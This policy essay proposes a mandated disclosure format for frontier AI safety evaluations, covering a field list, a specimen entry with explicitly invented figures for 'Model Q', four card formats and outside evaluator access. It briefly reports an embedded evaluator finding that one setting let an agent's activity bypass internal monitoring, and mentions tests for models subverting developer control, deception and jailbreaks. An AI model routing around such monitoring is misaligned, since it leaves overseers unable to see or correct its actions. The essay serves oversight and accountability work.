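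The first official figures will show roughly how many incidents companies reported, but not which models were involved. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymised totals. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

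## What a mandated format would need to add

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois do not specify what a summary of a risk assessment must contain. A mandated format would list the contents field by field. The gaps researchers have measured suggest eight fields.

| What readers often cannot tell | Field that would help | Do the state laws require it in public? |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model got the score, and whether results changed later | Exact version tested, how it differs from the released one, and a dated change log | No |
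| Whether a low score reflects weak testing | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, limits on time and tokens, any fine-tuning | No, only a summary of results |
| Whether a score is alarming | Human experts' scores on the same version of the test | No |
| Whether the developer chose its conclusion after seeing the results | Threshold, the reason for it and the date the developer set it | In part: thresholds for capabilities, not for tests |
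| Whether the model lacks knowledge or just refuses | Scores with and without safeguards | No |
| Whether anyone had time to act on the results | Working days for review, for staff and for outside testers | No, only how much outsiders took part |
| What risk the model posed before release | Date staff began using it, and which tests they had finished by then | Only the general approach; risk summaries go to the state in confidence |
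| Whether a missing hazard means no danger or no test | A "not tested" entry for each listed hazard | No |

The EU's Code of Practice asks for a fuller report, but the public may get only a summary of it.

Developers could fill in most of these fields easily because they already have the information. The human baseline is the main exception, since recruiting virologists takes time and money. A format could let developers cite scores that a test's designers have already published, as long as the experts and the model took the same version of the test. If no baseline exists, the developer should have to state that.

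The "not tested" entry may be the most useful of the eight. At present, a developer that never tested a model for help with cyberattacks can leave out the subject. With a fixed list of hazards, it would have to write something next to each one. A false entry would also be easier to sue over than an omission. SB 53 already prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a large developer that wrote "tested" without running a test would risk a penalty.

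The field for internal use needs an earlier deadline than the others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A form due on release would come too late for hazards like this, so the developer would have to complete a first version when its staff start using the model, even if only a regulator sees it at that stage.

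### A specimen entry

For a single biology test, the fields might look like this. The model, the test and all the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model Q 3.1, build of March 9. The build released on April 6 had two more weeks of training and was not retested. |
| What the test measures | Finding mistakes in virology protocols (200 unpublished questions; one redacted sample attached) |
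| Elicitation | Version trained not to refuse; web search; one attempt and 50,000 tokens per question |
| Human baseline | 24 virologists averaged 40% on the same questions, with web search and 30 minutes per question |
| Threshold | Rule out expert-level skill only if the whole confidence interval is below 40%. Set on February 3. |
| Score without safeguards | 36% (95% confidence interval 29–43%) |
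| Score with safeguards | 2%; the model refused 188 of the 200 questions |
| Conclusion | Capability not ruled out; release relies on safeguards |
| Time for review | 15 working days for staff, 8 for the outside evaluator |
| Internal use | Since February 23, two weeks before this test |
| Not tested | Help during real laboratory work; languages other than English |
| Withheld | Full prompts. The outside evaluator has read them and confirms that they do not affect the conclusion. |
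| Changes | April 20: corrected the number of virologists from 25 to 24 |

The full entry shows that the difference between Model Q's score and the human experts' is within the margin of error, so under its own rule, the developer cannot rule out the capability. It also shows that nobody tested the exact version released to the public. In a short summary, the developer could leave out both facts and truthfully write that Model Q scored below human experts, which sounds reassuring. An entry like this takes less than a page, so even 20 would be far shorter than Anthropic's longest system cards.

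### Four proposed formats

Researchers have proposed several formats that include some of these fields. Chae and colleagues designed a "safety card" for open-weight models. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form that describes an evaluation and the people who carried it out. The EvalCard, from Dhar and colleagues, puts a model's test results on one sheet. The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results and shows what is missing from them.

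| Format | What one card covers | Who fills it in | Trial on real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety card | An open-weight model | Its developer | None reported |
| Audit card | One evaluation | The evaluator | 20 evaluation reports |
| EvalCard | One model's test results | Its developer | 3 models |
| Evaluation Card | Published results for a model or benchmark | Software | 5,816 models |

The safety card's main addition is a record of the earlier models that influenced a new one. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or have the older model grade the new one's answers. The new model can then pick up the older one's biases and refusal habits, even if the developer copied none of its parameters. On the safety card, developers name every such upstream model and state what it influenced. A section on alignment provenance records whether the feedback that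 taught the model to behave safely came from people, another model or fixed rules.

The card also includes operational tests of how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it. The developer describes what happened when testers made a harmful request directly, reworded it, presented it as fiction, built up to it over several turns, or used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards). The developer also reports how much effort it took to remove the safeguards and lists what was not tested. Because copied risk sections are common on Hugging Face, anyone who fine-tunes the model is supposed to update or replace the card.

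The card makes numerical results optional, and many of its safety questions are tick boxes, such as whether the model resists role-play jailbreaks. It sets no standard for when a developer may tick a box. It has sections on medical advice, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety, but none on biological or chemical weapons. To cover those hazards, it would need fields like STREAM's.

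The audit card covers who carried out an evaluation, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues used it to score 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 to 2 points per item. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and pay. None stated when its findings would expire, for example after further training. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two called for details of evaluators' access.

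These results are good evidence that readers rarely learn how freely an evaluator could work. They measure only how thorough the reporting was, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get the full score for that item. The sample also predates SB 53 and the much longer cards of 2026.

In the EvalCard trial, Dhar and colleagues found no safety results for Gemini Flash 2.0 or Qwen3. Google's blog post about Gemini mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no findings. The safety score for OLMo 2 was an average over six datasets, so a good result on one risk could hide a bad result on another. The EvalCards proposal also calls for a procedure for disputing a developer's claims, with a deadline for the reply. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the format helps readers.

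The trial of Evaluation Cards was much larger, with about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. The developers' figure may be zero partly because some developers gave their settings in documents that the software does not read.

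When Reuel and colleagues compared results that several organisations had reported for the same metric, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Differences in settings may explain some of this disagreement. None of the 635 benchmarks in the database linked to a preregistration, a dated plan of what the testers decided in advance. The software gives no grades, so each reader has to decide how much a missing setting matters.

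None of the four formats has all eight fields, but they complement each other fairly well. A legislature could take the description of each test from STREAM, the questions about evaluators from the audit card, and the questions about upstream models from the safety card. If developers had to submit these disclosures in a machine-readable form, as Illinois will require for risk summaries, software like Evaluation Cards could compare them across companies.

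### How outsiders could check the entries

A developer could complete every field and still give false answers, so someone outside the company has to be able to check them. How much an outsider can find out depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels:

- At AL1, evaluators can only question the model and read its outputs, and they get minimal information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
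- At AL2, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial background information. This suits a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- At AL3, they have full access to the internals, can fine-tune the model and get comprehensive information. This suits a release that depends on the evaluators' results.

For outside testers, time matters as much as access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. The EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access and time but does not define either. A mandated format could require developers to state the level of access and number of days testers had, which would take one line.

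Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine a company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on the company's own statements. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so even a good audit still depends partly on the company's honesty.

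Unlike the auditors in Illinois, the auditors Brundage and colleagues propose would judge a company against outside standards and industry practice as well as its own framework.

Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator found a way to route an agent's activity around the monitoring by changing one setting. An outside tester would have had little chance of finding this.

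The second such assessment was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both companies have since expanded these arrangements. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's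 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Readers therefore need to know the terms of an evaluator's access as well as the findings. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and a mandated format could give every evaluator this right. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

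Evaluators can check specific claims more easily than vague ones. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. For example, they could test the claim in the specimen that Model Q refused 188 of 200 questions.

Outsiders can attest to material that has to stay secret. SB 53 does not require anyone to confirm that a developer's redactions are harmless. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive details from an evaluator's report. The evaluator would then state whether the missing details are material to the conclusions. The same rule would work for the developer's own form, as in the "Withheld" row of the specimen. This safeguard is modest because readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but it would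 make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result by claiming that it is too dangerous to publish.

### Hazardous details, leaked questions and trade secrets

Publishing some details, such as the prompts used in pathogen tests, would help attackers. Anthropic cites this risk as one reason it shows evaluators information that it will not publish. The best solution is to put such details in a confidential annex for the regulator and include an evaluator's attestation in the public version. Most of the fields do not need the annex, because information such as the date of a threshold or the number of attempts would not help anyone make a weapon.

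Published questions can leak into the training data of later models, but the developer can leave the one sample question it publishes out of the score. Outsiders still cannot repeat a private test. An independent body could hold the questions and run the test itself, which would also stop a developer from training on them.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection to the safety card than to the other formats. A developer may have good commercial reasons not to reveal how it trained a model, or it may want to hide that it used a competitor's output without permission. Test results and test conditions reveal much less about how to build a rival model. Giving evaluators deep access also carries some risk, since a model's word probabilities can be enough to work out details such as its size. In their paper on access, Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use,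 including non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not remove them.

### Cost, box-ticking and outdated forms

A long form would heavily burden a small team, and the usual solution is a size threshold. But Chae and colleagues point out that SB 53's threshold excludes most open-weight models, and they suggest duties that increase with a model's capability. A short form for every developer, with "not tested" as an acceptable answer, would take almost no effort. Developers would have to complete the full form only for models that do well on a basic screening test for dangerous capabilities or come from a large company.

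Someone who fine-tunes an existing model could refer to the original card and record only the changes. Chae and colleagues also want a new safety evaluation after any significant modification, which few hobbyists would carry out. Those who don't could write "not tested since fine-tuning" on the card, which would at least warn users that the original results may no longer apply.

Evaluators would have more paperwork too. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time from people who are already short of it, especially in small organisations. Software could fill in many of the settings from test records.

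The most serious objection is that developers would fill in the form without improving anything. Tens of thousands of risk sections on Hugging Face are blank, which shows how easily this happens when nobody checks. Critics of mandatory disclosure also argue that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that model card readers are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. That is reasonable for companies that build products on a model, but not for the general public.

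A mandated format would guard better against box-ticking if it required numbers instead of ticks and auditors checked some of them at random. Auditors also need to be free to choose their own tests, or companies will prepare only for the ones they expect. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing itself could become a checkbox exercise, and propose a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

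No study has shown that people make better decisions with any of the four formats. Dhar and colleagues suggest comparing short and detailed versions to test whether readers can spot unsupported claims. A legislature could commission such an experiment before making a form compulsory. Researchers could give one group a conventional summary of Model Q and another the specimen entry, then ask both groups whether the developer had ruled out the danger.

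A fixed form can also go out of date within months, as new models reach the limits of existing tests and new hazards appear. The law could therefore list the questions that developers must answer, and let an agency update the list of hazards and the accepted tests. Each result should have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding lapse once its key assumptions no longer hold, for example because the company has changed the model. Frequent changes to the form would make it hard to compare models over time, so core fields such as the version tested, the elicitation and the human baseline should stay the same. Readers of the GPT-4 card needed this information in 2023, as readers of the GPT-6.2 card do now.
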